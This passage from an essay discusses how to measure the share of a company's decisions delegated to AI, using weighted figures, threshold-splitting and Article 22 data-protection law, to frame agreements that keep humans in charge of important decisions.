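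Numbers matter differently too. A rejected candidate gets no comfort from hearing that people reviewed 95% of the other applications, which is why the ICO insists on involvement in every case. Someone worried about control over the company might accept a good deal of routine delegation if people still made the important decisions. That calls for a weighted figure:

*weighted share delegated = value of the delegated decisions ÷ value of all decisions*

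Suppose 190 of the company's 200 projects cost $12 million each and the other ten cost $300 million each, for a total of $5.28 billion. If managers rubber-stamp 100 of the small projects and review the rest, they have delegated 50% of the decisions but 23% of the money. If they rubber-stamp only the ten large ones, they have delegated 5% of the decisions but 57% of the money. Counting rubber-stamped projects makes the first case look ten times worse, but an inspector who cares about authority should worry more about the second.

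A decision's cost is a crude measure of its importance. Choosing which AI to use, or what it should look for in a proposal, costs little but influences all 200 projects, so an agreement might reserve such choices for humans regardless of cost. The company could also split a $300 million project into 31 pieces of about $9.7 million, each just below the $10 million threshold. Small decisions can also add up when nobody is trying to avoid a threshold. In a 2026 claim on the Dutch courts' website, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 by letting software set the pay for each ride and choose which driver gets it. Each fare is only a few euros, but together the fares make up a driver's income.

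An agreement about authority can still borrow much from data protection law. The requirements that a reviewer be competent, have real authority and act before the decision takes effect make as much sense for decisions about warehouses as for decisions about job applicants. Spot checks become useful here, even though they can't protect applicants whose cases nobody checked, because a random sample can show what share of decisions managers left to the AI.

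The parties should write these requirements out in full, because an agreement that adopted a statute's definition would change whenever a legislature made a new trade-off between efficiency and protection. Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026 with rules that permit most automated decisions with safeguards. The European Commission proposed rewriting the original Article 22 in November 2025, and PPC Land reports that the new text would expressly let an organisation automate a decision even if a human could have made it.
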